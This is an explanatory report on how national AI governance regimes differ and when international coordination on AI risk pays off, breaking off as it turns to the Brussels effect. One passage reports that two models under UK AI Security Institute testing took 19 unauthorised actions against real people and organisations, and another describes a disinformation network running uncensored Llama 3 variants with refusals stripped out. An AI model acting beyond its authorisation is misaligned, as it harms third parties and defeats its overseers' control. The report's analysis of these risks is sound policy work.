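# Synergy between national AI governance regimes and the international response to AI risk

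## How countries govern AI and what it means for their rules to work together

AI governance is the body of laws, codes, technical standards and public agencies through which societies steer how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Most of it is national. The European Union, treated here as one jurisdiction, has a statute with heavy fines. Japan's statute has no fines, and Singapore relies mainly on guidance. In the United States, several states have passed binding laws, while the federal government asks companies to cooperate voluntarily. Together, a jurisdiction's measures make up its national AI governance regime. AI models cross borders easily, by download, and since 2023 governments have been trying to make their separate regimes work together. People disagree about how much depends on whether they succeed.

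CopyCop, a Russian influence network, illustrates the difficulty. It uses Llama 3, a language model that the American company Meta trained and released with open weights, so anyone can download, alter and run it. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) identified two uncensored versions that CopyCop probably uses to write its articles, on machines it runs itself. The network's websites sat on Russian infrastructure, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. They number more than 300, according to the OECD incident database entry *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025). The network's targets included Moldova, before its 2025 parliamentary election, and Armenia, before its 2026 election.

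No single government controls that whole chain. The US has authority over Meta, but a new duty on Meta would not retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded. Russia has authority over the operators and supports them. Moldova can block a website, but the network can open another. Testing in the US, before release, how easily a user can remove a model's refusals would help Moldova as much as the US, and advocates of coordination have this kind of gain in mind. However, no agreement between the US and Moldova would bind Russia.

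### The basic terms

Hard law means binding rules that an authority or a court can enforce. Since 2 December 2026, for instance, the EU has prohibited AI systems whose purpose is to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Soft law covers codes, principles, standards and commitments that carry no legal penalty of their own, such as the safety pledge that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

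Synergy between regimes means that one regime's measures make another's more effective. For example, if British testers find a way around a model's safeguards, EU inspectors then know where to look. Coordination is any arrangement between regimes meant to produce synergy, and it comes in stronger and weaker forms. Harmonisation makes the rules the same or nearly the same. The EU's AI Act, for instance, gives 27 member states a single definition of a high-risk AI system, when each might otherwise have had its own. Regulatory interoperability leaves the rules different but lets work done under one count towards another. In 2023 the US and Singapore published a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of the American AI Risk Management Framework to those of Singapore's AI Verify, so that a company could reuse its paperwork for one framework for the other.

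Coordination aims at synergy, but neither identical rules nor a crosswalk guarantees it. If two authorities enforce the same text and each run the same test without knowing of the other's, the company pays for both tests and nobody learns anything extra. Very different regimes can help each other a good deal if one publishes what the other needs. Regimes can also get in each other's way, for example when a confidentiality rule in one country stops a test result from reaching another. To judge whether the regimes below can work together, it is more useful to ask what each one produces (documents, test results, incident reports) and who outside the country may see it than to ask which is strictest.

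### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It classifies AI systems mostly by how they could harm people. The Act bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or access to essential services, and those built into regulated products. They must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, and a procedure called a conformity assessment must show that they do. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled.

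A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can serve many uses and include those behind ChatGPT. Their providers must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies largely by whether the computation used in training exceeds a threshold, must also address harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

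Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the Yicai report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose (Article 92), and order corrective measures (Article 93), including taking the model off the market. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

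The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is uncertain whether the office can do much more than that quickly, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Thirty-six people cannot examine every frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest current capability) from scratch. They will have to rely on what companies hand over and, if they can get it, on what testers in other countries have already found. This gives the EU a practical reason to want coordination, apart from any broader arguments for it.

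In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act before its largest part had started to apply. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the delay was partly due to late technical standards, without which companies had no agreed way to show that they comply. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and Council rejected this and set fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates make it easier for foreign governments to align their own timetables, but they do not guarantee that the standards will be ready in time. Companies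 that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as its design stays the same.

The omnibus also changed who supervises which AI systems. The AI Office now has exclusive supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Cuatrecasas notes exceptions, including systems that police and border authorities use. National authorities still supervise most high-risk systems, and many of them are behind. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was. A regulator in Seoul or Sacramento who wants to discuss a frontier model therefore has one contact in Brussels, but may need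 to find as many as 27 across the EU to discuss recruitment software.

### The United States

US states acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, including how they draw on national and international standards. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Foreign governments can read these documents for free. Developers must notify the state of serious safety incidents, and the law protects employee whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

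Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it close to California's text. New York in effect harmonised its law with California's by copying it, without any agreement between the two states. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in spring 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most demanding state bills failed, and the ones that mirror what companies already do became law. That makes the state laws easy for other regimes to work with, but it also limits how much they reveal beyond what a careful company would have written down anyway.

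The US federal executive has chosen voluntary cooperation, with a strong emphasis on national security. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

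The framework that followed came out of a White House meeting on 4 August 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to it, but the administration declined to publish it, so outsiders know its terms largely through press reports. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible and that officials from several agencies review them in high-security environments. It also reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined the capability and risk conditions. Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework, which would exclude the type of model that CopyCop used and the Chinese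 releases that worry Washington most. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some of this secrecy is defensible. A published list of cyber tests would help attackers, and developers could train their models specifically to pass the tests. But a British or European testing body can't base its own work on a threshold it isn't allowed to read, and the order attaches nondisclosure requirements to whatever access companies grant. The current American federal review may well make American releases safer while giving other regimes almost nothing to use.

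A second round of promises came in late September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It covers internal controls over what models can do and how they behave, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

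Congress has produced rival proposals. One, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in early June. It would create federal requirements for frontier developers and, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, would override state laws on model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could displace three state frontier laws. The draft would also give a firm legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models and serves as the American AI safety institute. Lawyers at LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but argued that Congress should not pass it as written.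 They want a narrower override of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers.

By August Trahan was also co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would place oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. In September the press reported a Senate draft from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It appears to be the toughest of the three, since it would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. It too would override state AI laws. When Stan (2026) summarised the reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, no text was public and the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. At the end of September Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with the president opposed to legislation.

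The dispute over which US agency should test AI models also matters abroad. Civilian institutes in London, Tokyo or Singapore can exchange methods with CAISI as fellow technical agencies, but exchanging them with the NSA would be harder without intelligence ties. The UK has built such ties over decades, while the EU as a body has nothing comparable. The future of the state laws is just as unsettled. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has already intervened on xAI's side in a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Foreign regulators may also be unable to rely on the frameworks published under California's statute, because Congress may still override it.

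### China

China regulates AI with separate rules for different types of service. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes, in January 2023. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services followed on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use that doesn't reach the public. A provider whose service can shape public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI directly and raises the fines for serious breaches.

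China relies mostly on non-binding instruments to address the dangers that dominate the American and European debate over frontier models. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later, and these cover misuse for weapons and loss of human control. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a risk management framework for frontier models that resembles the ones Western developers publish.

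China and the EU both have binding rules on labelling synthetic content, and it is easy to imagine mapping one set of rules to the other. On catastrophic risk, the EU has enforceable duties, while China has guidance. China's regulator collected its filings largely to control content, so even an outsider with full access to them probably couldn't learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

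### South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires labels on generative AI output, sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, adds safety duties for the largest models, and requires big foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The representative requirement may matter more than the fine, because the Korean ministry will have someone in the country to ask for information.

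Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025, contains no penalties. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister, directs companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate harmful cases and issue guidance. Voluntary guidelines set out detailed expectations for businesses.

The United Kingdom has left AI mostly to existing regulators, who apply general principles within their own fields. What sets it apart is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models by agreement with the companies that make them. Nolan reports that in July 2026, while the institute was running cybersecurity evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and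 turned off key safeguards, so the episode reflects the test conditions as much as the models. Still, a purely voluntary arrangement produced findings that the institute disclosed and regulators everywhere could read.

Singapore published its first model AI governance framework in 2019 and later added frameworks for generative AI and AI agents. It also offers AI Verify, a toolkit for companies that want to test their own AI systems. Its binding rules are narrow, such as a ban on deepfakes of election candidates. As a small market with no frontier developer of its own, Singapore has little to gain from writing rules nobody else uses, and it has focused on making its frameworks match others'.

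### Hard and soft law inside the same regime

Each of these regimes mixes binding and voluntary rules. The EU's AI Act is binding but leaves much of its detail to voluntary codes of practice. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how. Providers that sign and follow the code can cite it as evidence of compliance, while those that refuse to sign, as Meta did, have the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance some other way. A second voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua. A government that wants its own practice to fit the EU's would do better to study the codes than the Act.

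California went in the other direction. Frontier developers began writing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and SB 53 now requires the large ones to publish and follow theirs. In China, a national standard sets out security requirements for generative AI services. The standard is formally optional, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to get through the compulsory filing. Some observers also see the American federal framework as licensing in practice, although the executive order rules out licensing. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in remarks that Nolan quotes. He may be overstating it, since a company can still refuse to take part. But a company has unwritten incentives to agree if it hopes to sell to the government or to see its customers among the "trusted partners".

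Whether a regime is legally binding matters less for connecting it to another than it seems. Japan's statute is binding but carries no penalty, and the British institute has examined some of the most capable models in the world without any legal power over developers. Legal force does affect how long an arrangement will last once a company no longer wants it. If the AI Office came to depend on British test results, a developer that fell out with the British government could end the supply at any time, and the EU would need its own powers, and more than 36 people, to replace it. The table shows the position in December 2026, and the penalties listed are specific to AI unless otherwise stated.

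| Regime | Main instrument | Binding? | Authority | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, as amended by the 2026 omnibus | Yes, in stages to August 2028 | AI Office; national authorities | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices; 3% or €15 million for general-purpose models |
| US, federal | Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework; Joint Commitment | No | NSA director designates models; several agencies review them | None |
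| California | SB 53 | Yes | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York | RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Attorney general; office in the Department of Financial Services | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI; labelling rules | Yes, for public-facing services | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of service; fines under other statutes, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for personal-data violations |
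| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes, with fines on hold | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Yes, without penalties | AI Strategy Headquarters | None |
| UK | Principles for existing regulators; voluntary model testing | No | Sector regulators; AI Security Institute | None |
| Singapore | Model governance frameworks; AI Verify | No, apart from narrow laws | Infocomm Media Development Authority | None under the frameworks |

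## Deciding which AI risks need countries to act together

International coordination takes officials' time and limits a country's freedom to act, so governments have reason to save it for problems they handle badly alone. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What should be internationalised in AI governance?*, argue that some AI issues need no international cooperation and give four reasons why others do. Harm may cross borders. Companies may move risky work to places with laxer rules (regulatory arbitrage). Some governments lack the capacity to govern AI properly. Incompatible rules can split markets or make safety measures less effective. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the same four reasons in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review whose advisers included nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

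Many AI harms fall mostly within one country. Suppose a Korean employer uses software that ranks women below equally qualified men. The applicants and the employer are in Korea, and a Korean authority can order the employer to stop. The language model behind the software may well be American, and employers in ten other countries may use it too. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in a widely used model can spread to everything that companies build on it. So the Korean authority should tell its counterparts what it found, but the eleven countries don't need a common definition of discrimination. A freely downloadable model that helps people build a biological weapon is different because it endangers people in countries that have no authority over its developer.

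### How national efforts combine

Protection from a harm that crosses borders is a public good. Once it exists everyone benefits, including countries that did nothing to provide it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. How much damage this free riding does depends on how national efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that they simply add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. If xᵢ is the effort of country i, and X is the protection that everyone gets, the three rules are:

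- sum of efforts: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ
- best shot: X = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His example of a sum is cutting greenhouse gases, where only the total matters. Each country makes only the cuts that are worthwhile for itself, which are too few because it ignores the benefit to everyone else. Gathering evidence about rare AI failures works in much the same way. Every country's reports add to the evidence, and if one country reports nothing, others can partly make up for it. A group that covers half the world therefore gets a good part of the benefit.

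Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, since one country that still has the disease can reinfect the rest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the same reasoning to AI and conclude that every jurisdiction where companies develop or deploy AI needs basic safety capabilities and monitoring. The clearest case is the release of a dangerous open-weight model. If four governments prevent such releases and a fifth doesn't, people everywhere can download the fifth country's model.

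The weak link often lacks money rather than willingness. Eradicating smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year, according to figures Barrett cites, while all international assistance to the campaign totaled about $98 million. One rich country could have paid for all of that assistance and still profited. Yet rich countries voluntarily gave so little that the campaign nearly failed.

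Laboratory experiments give some grounds for optimism about weakest-link problems. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Someone who slacks under the weakest-link rule can't count on others to make up the difference. However, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, found that groups do especially badly under this rule when nobody knows how much effort is enough. AI regulators face this uncertainty, because nobody can say how much testing makes a model safe to release. Lax rules may also attract business from other countries, which gives a country a reason to slack beyond saving effort.

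A new safety technique is a best-shot good. If researchers in one country find a reliable way to stop users from removing a model's safeguards, developers everywhere can adopt it. Barrett gives the example of the polio vaccines, which Americans developed for Americans and the whole world now uses. He adds that if the benefit to the country that gains most is greater than the cost of the good, that country will probably pay for it alone, without any agreement. If the cost is greater than that country's benefit but less than the combined benefit to all countries, they need to share the cost. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, think AI safety research may be underfunded by default for this kind of reason, and they describe a joint international research project as a remedy.

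Rivals can share some AI safety research with little harm to themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange, and lists certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as candidates. Other techniques are riskier to share. Blomquist and colleagues point out that better tools for interpreting a model's inner workings may improve oversight but also help developers build more capable systems, so a government may withhold them from competitors.

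Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* adds two further types, which a post by AI Impacts (2016) describes in applying the scheme to AI. In mutual restraint, countries all refrain from something, such as nuclear testing. This is hard to enforce because each country gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. In coordination, in Barrett's narrow sense, countries all do the same thing, such as following a technical standard. Coordination largely enforces itself once enough countries have joined. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 because its neighbours already did, and a common format for AI incident reports could spread in the same way.

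Reducing most AI risks involves several types of task, so it works better to classify the tasks than the risks. For the risk that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, preventing the release of a model that gives real help is a weakest-link task, inventing a better safeguard is a best-shot task, and collecting reports of attempted misuse is a sum task. Whether each task needs a treaty has a fairly clear answer, but whether "AI and bioweapons" as a whole needs one does not.

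### An illustration with five developers

In an example with invented numbers, five developers in different countries each have a 2% chance per year of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe. If these risks are independent, the chance that none of them does so in a given year is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6%.

Four of the countries now adopt rules that cut each of their developers' chance of a catastrophic release to 0.5%. The joint risk falls to 1 − (0.995⁴ × 0.98), or 3.9%. Then some risky work moves to the fifth country, where the chance of a catastrophic release rises to 6%. The joint risk climbs back to 7.9%, erasing most of the gain. If the four countries halved their developers' risk again, to 0.25%, the joint risk would only fall to 6.9%. If all five developers were at 0.5%, it would be 2.5%.

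The four countries are still better off than they were before adopting their rules. The rules would stop helping only if the fifth developer's chance rose to about 7.8%, nearly four times its starting level. The illustration assumes that developers relocate on roughly this scale, but whether they do is an empirical question.

It also assumes independence, meaning that one developer's failure doesn't change the likelihood of another's. That is doubtful. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. Developers that rely on the same safety test would also miss the same problems. The table compares independence with the two extremes.

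| Yearly chance for each developer | Independent | Failures coincide as far as possible | Failures never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at 2% | 9.6% | 2% | 10% |
| Four at 0.5%, the fifth at 2% | 3.9% | 2% | 4% |
| Four at 0.5%, the fifth at 6% | 7.9% | 6% | 8% |
| All five at 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

When failures coincide, the joint risk equals that of the most dangerous developer, which is the pure weakest-link rule. The four countries' rules then do not reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe, and relocation triples that chance from its starting level. The rules still reduce the number of developers that fail at once. When failures are independent, dangerous releases fall between a weakest link and a sum. Partial coalitions then reduce the risk somewhat, but the least careful developer soon accounts for most of what remains.

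### The race argument

In the illustration, the fifth country gets riskier because work moves there. Competition can also make every developer less careful, even if none of them moves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists this pressure among researchers' main reasons for preferring international agreements to domestic regulation alone. It also lists harms that cross borders and a global hardware supply chain that no country can check by itself. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own industry if they think other countries aren't adopting comparable ones.

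*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

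If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to its risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team settles at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that is 1 or more. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

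The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses all three formulas to calculate the chance that a race ends in disaster when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and the largest possible capability advantage counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution (μ = 2).

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
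| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, and Armstrong and colleagues find the same in most cases. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Reducing enmity always helps. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the 60% in the table drops to 20%. The paper therefore recommends building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims, all forms of coordination.

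The result on information is more awkward for advocates of coordination, because much of what they propose is information sharing. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. When both enmity and the importance of capability are low, though, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. But the information in the model is about who is ahead, so the result gives no reason to withhold warnings about a newly discovered danger or methods for making an AI system safer. A government that shares test results with a rival should therefore separate findings that a safeguard fails from findings about what its AI systems can now do. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and *Superintelligence and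 the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it makes robust public debate about the risks harder.

The model leaves out much of real competition. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that it is a static game, so teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. Every precaution slows a team down, no regulator can punish anyone, and countries without a team don't appear. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) lets two teams compete over many rounds and adds a chance that others discover a careless team, which then earns nothing. Governments could influence this race by using inspections to raise that chance.

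*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such races and found that participants' unsafe choices depended on what their opponent did, their position in the race and how the first round went. These findings came from exploratory analyses of a short, stylised game, but they suggest that countries and companies that are behind need more attention than the leader, who gets most of it in public debate. Neither the models nor the experiment can be used to estimate how likely a real disaster is. They show how careful people can end up taking risks that they would all prefer to avoid, which is enough to justify looking for agreements that remove the temptation.

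### The case against acting together

Bengio and colleagues describe the drawbacks of international coordination as well as its benefits. Coordination limits national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules and can require long negotiations between countries with different priorities and values. It can also leave governments less freedom to fit rules to their own culture, economy and institutions.

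The sovereignty objection rests partly on differences in what countries want and how much power they have. Barrett observes that peoples and governments want different things, so any world authority would favour some over others, and nobody can presume that the world would be better off with one. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) note that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet they describe the EU as banning facial recognition on that principle while China permits ethnic-recognition technology in the name of social stability. Few countries build frontier models, and common rules would probably reflect what those few want. Blomquist and colleagues report that poorer countries may see safety requirements as slowing their development, much as they saw limits on emissions.

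One reply is that countries can coordinate without giving up their own rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination does not require identical regulation, only attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create. Richer countries can also pay poorer ones to take part. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying since a 1990 amendment. And a country that stays out of an arrangement gains no control over models that other countries release. These are good answers when countries only exchange findings. They are weaker for weakest-link problems, where countries do give up some sovereignty because a common minimum works only if nobody opts out.

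Variety among national rules is useful because nobody yet knows which rules work. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management is limited, and that it is too early to judge in detail what the new laws in the EU, South Korea and California achieve. If those jurisdictions had all passed the same law, researchers would have nothing to compare. Variety helps with best-shot tasks, because the world can use the best of several different attempts. It is riskier for weakest-link tasks, where the worst attempt sets the result and one country's failed experiment can harm people in others. Governments also can't learn much from variety unless they measure results in comparable ways and publish them, which takes some coordination.

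International negotiations move more slowly than AI develops. Roberts and colleagues distinguish two sources of delay. The first is that states distrust each other and see AI as a source of advantage. The second is that the institutions where they meet have too many members, overlapping mandates and outdated procedures. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to implement it when Roberts and colleagues wrote. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Chatham House, a British policy institute, goes further, saying that competition between the US and China has stalled discussions on global AI governance.

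Roberts and colleagues conclude from this that governments should strengthen the links between existing bodies instead of founding a powerful new one. Talks in one forum can then advance while those in another are stuck, and an agreement among China, the EU and the US might be enough for the main risks. Their model is climate policy, which moved away from a single central bargain after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009. They admit that governments and companies can shirk or break their promises in such a system. This matters little for cooperation on research or incident data but a great deal for mutual restraint, where one defector can restart the race. Quick, loose arrangements therefore help least with the tasks that most need a firm agreement.

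A joint rule may also be a mistake that every participating country then shares. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof leave people exposed. Compute thresholds, which apply legal duties above a set amount of training computation, show how an ineffective measure could become entrenched. Developers have learned to improve models by using more computation when the model answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. One country can amend such a rule on its own, but a treaty's members have to agree on the change. Barrett adds that a standard can persist even when everyone would gain by replacing it, and some economists give the QWERTY keyboard as an example. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history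 of other international regimes to identify the advantages and disadvantages of centralising. Roberts and colleagues cite related work by the same three researchers to support the point that central mandates are often brittle.

Careful drafting can reduce this danger. The Montreal Protocol's members have amended it, and it now covers almost 100 chemicals. The EU postponed parts of its AI Act before they took effect, but it had a parliament and established voting rules, which most international arrangements lack. Countries can also agree on an outcome, such as testing whether users can remove a model's safeguards, and leave the method open. No drafting removes the risk entirely, which is a strong reason to keep detailed technical numbers out of any agreement that requires unanimous consent to change.

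### Questions to ask about a given risk

Blomquist and colleagues warn that it is wasteful to press individual firms to solve a problem that only countries together can solve, or to negotiate agreements on something that each organisation could do by itself. An official can avoid most of this waste by splitting a risk into tasks and asking the following questions about each one.

1. Can the government of the people at risk control the cause? If so, national law will usually do, and regulators need only tell each other what they find.
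2. Does the result depend on the total effort, the worst or the best? A total justifies starting with whoever is willing. If the worst effort decides, countries need a common minimum that reaches the least careful developer. If the best decides, they need access to the result and perhaps a way to share its cost.
3. Would someone do it anyway? One country may gain enough to pay alone, or companies may carry one jurisdiction's strict rules abroad because a single standard is cheaper for them. An agreement then adds little.
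4. What could a country that stays out gain, and how much harm could it do? Putting even rough numbers into the five-developer calculation shows whether a partial coalition is worth having.
5. Is the weakest country unable or unwilling? Money, training and shared tools help a country that is unable. One that is unwilling needs an incentive, and the others need some way to check what it does.
6. How confident are experts that the measure works, and how easily could members change it? Low confidence favours sharing evidence and setting short review periods over fixed common rules.

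CopyCop, the Russian network built on Meta's Llama 3, needs only one suitable model. Testing before release how easily users can strip out a model's refusals is therefore close to a weakest-link task, and Moldova, one of the network's targets, would want such tests in every country with a capable open-weight developer, including both China and the US. Developing software that recognises the network's articles is a best-shot task, because one government or company could supply it to all the others. Russian restraint would stop the articles at their source, but Russia supports the operators, so Moldova's diplomats would do better to work on other measures. Shared detection could begin without a treaty, while a common testing duty would take longer.

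## Judging whether developers escape strict rules or carry them abroad

A developer facing strict rules in one country and lax rules in another can move its risky work to the lax country, as the five-developer illustration assumed. It can also withhold its product from the strict market, sell a less careful version in the lax one, or apply the strict standard everywhere. Withholding the product deprives people in the strict market of a useful tool but adds no danger elsewhere. Moving the work or selling a less careful version can endanger people in the lax country and sometimes beyond it. Applying the strict standard everywhere also protects people whose own governments don't require it.

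Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" to describe how EU rules spread abroad when companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) was an early and detailed application of the idea to AI, published while the AI Act was still a draft.

### When one version is cheaper than two

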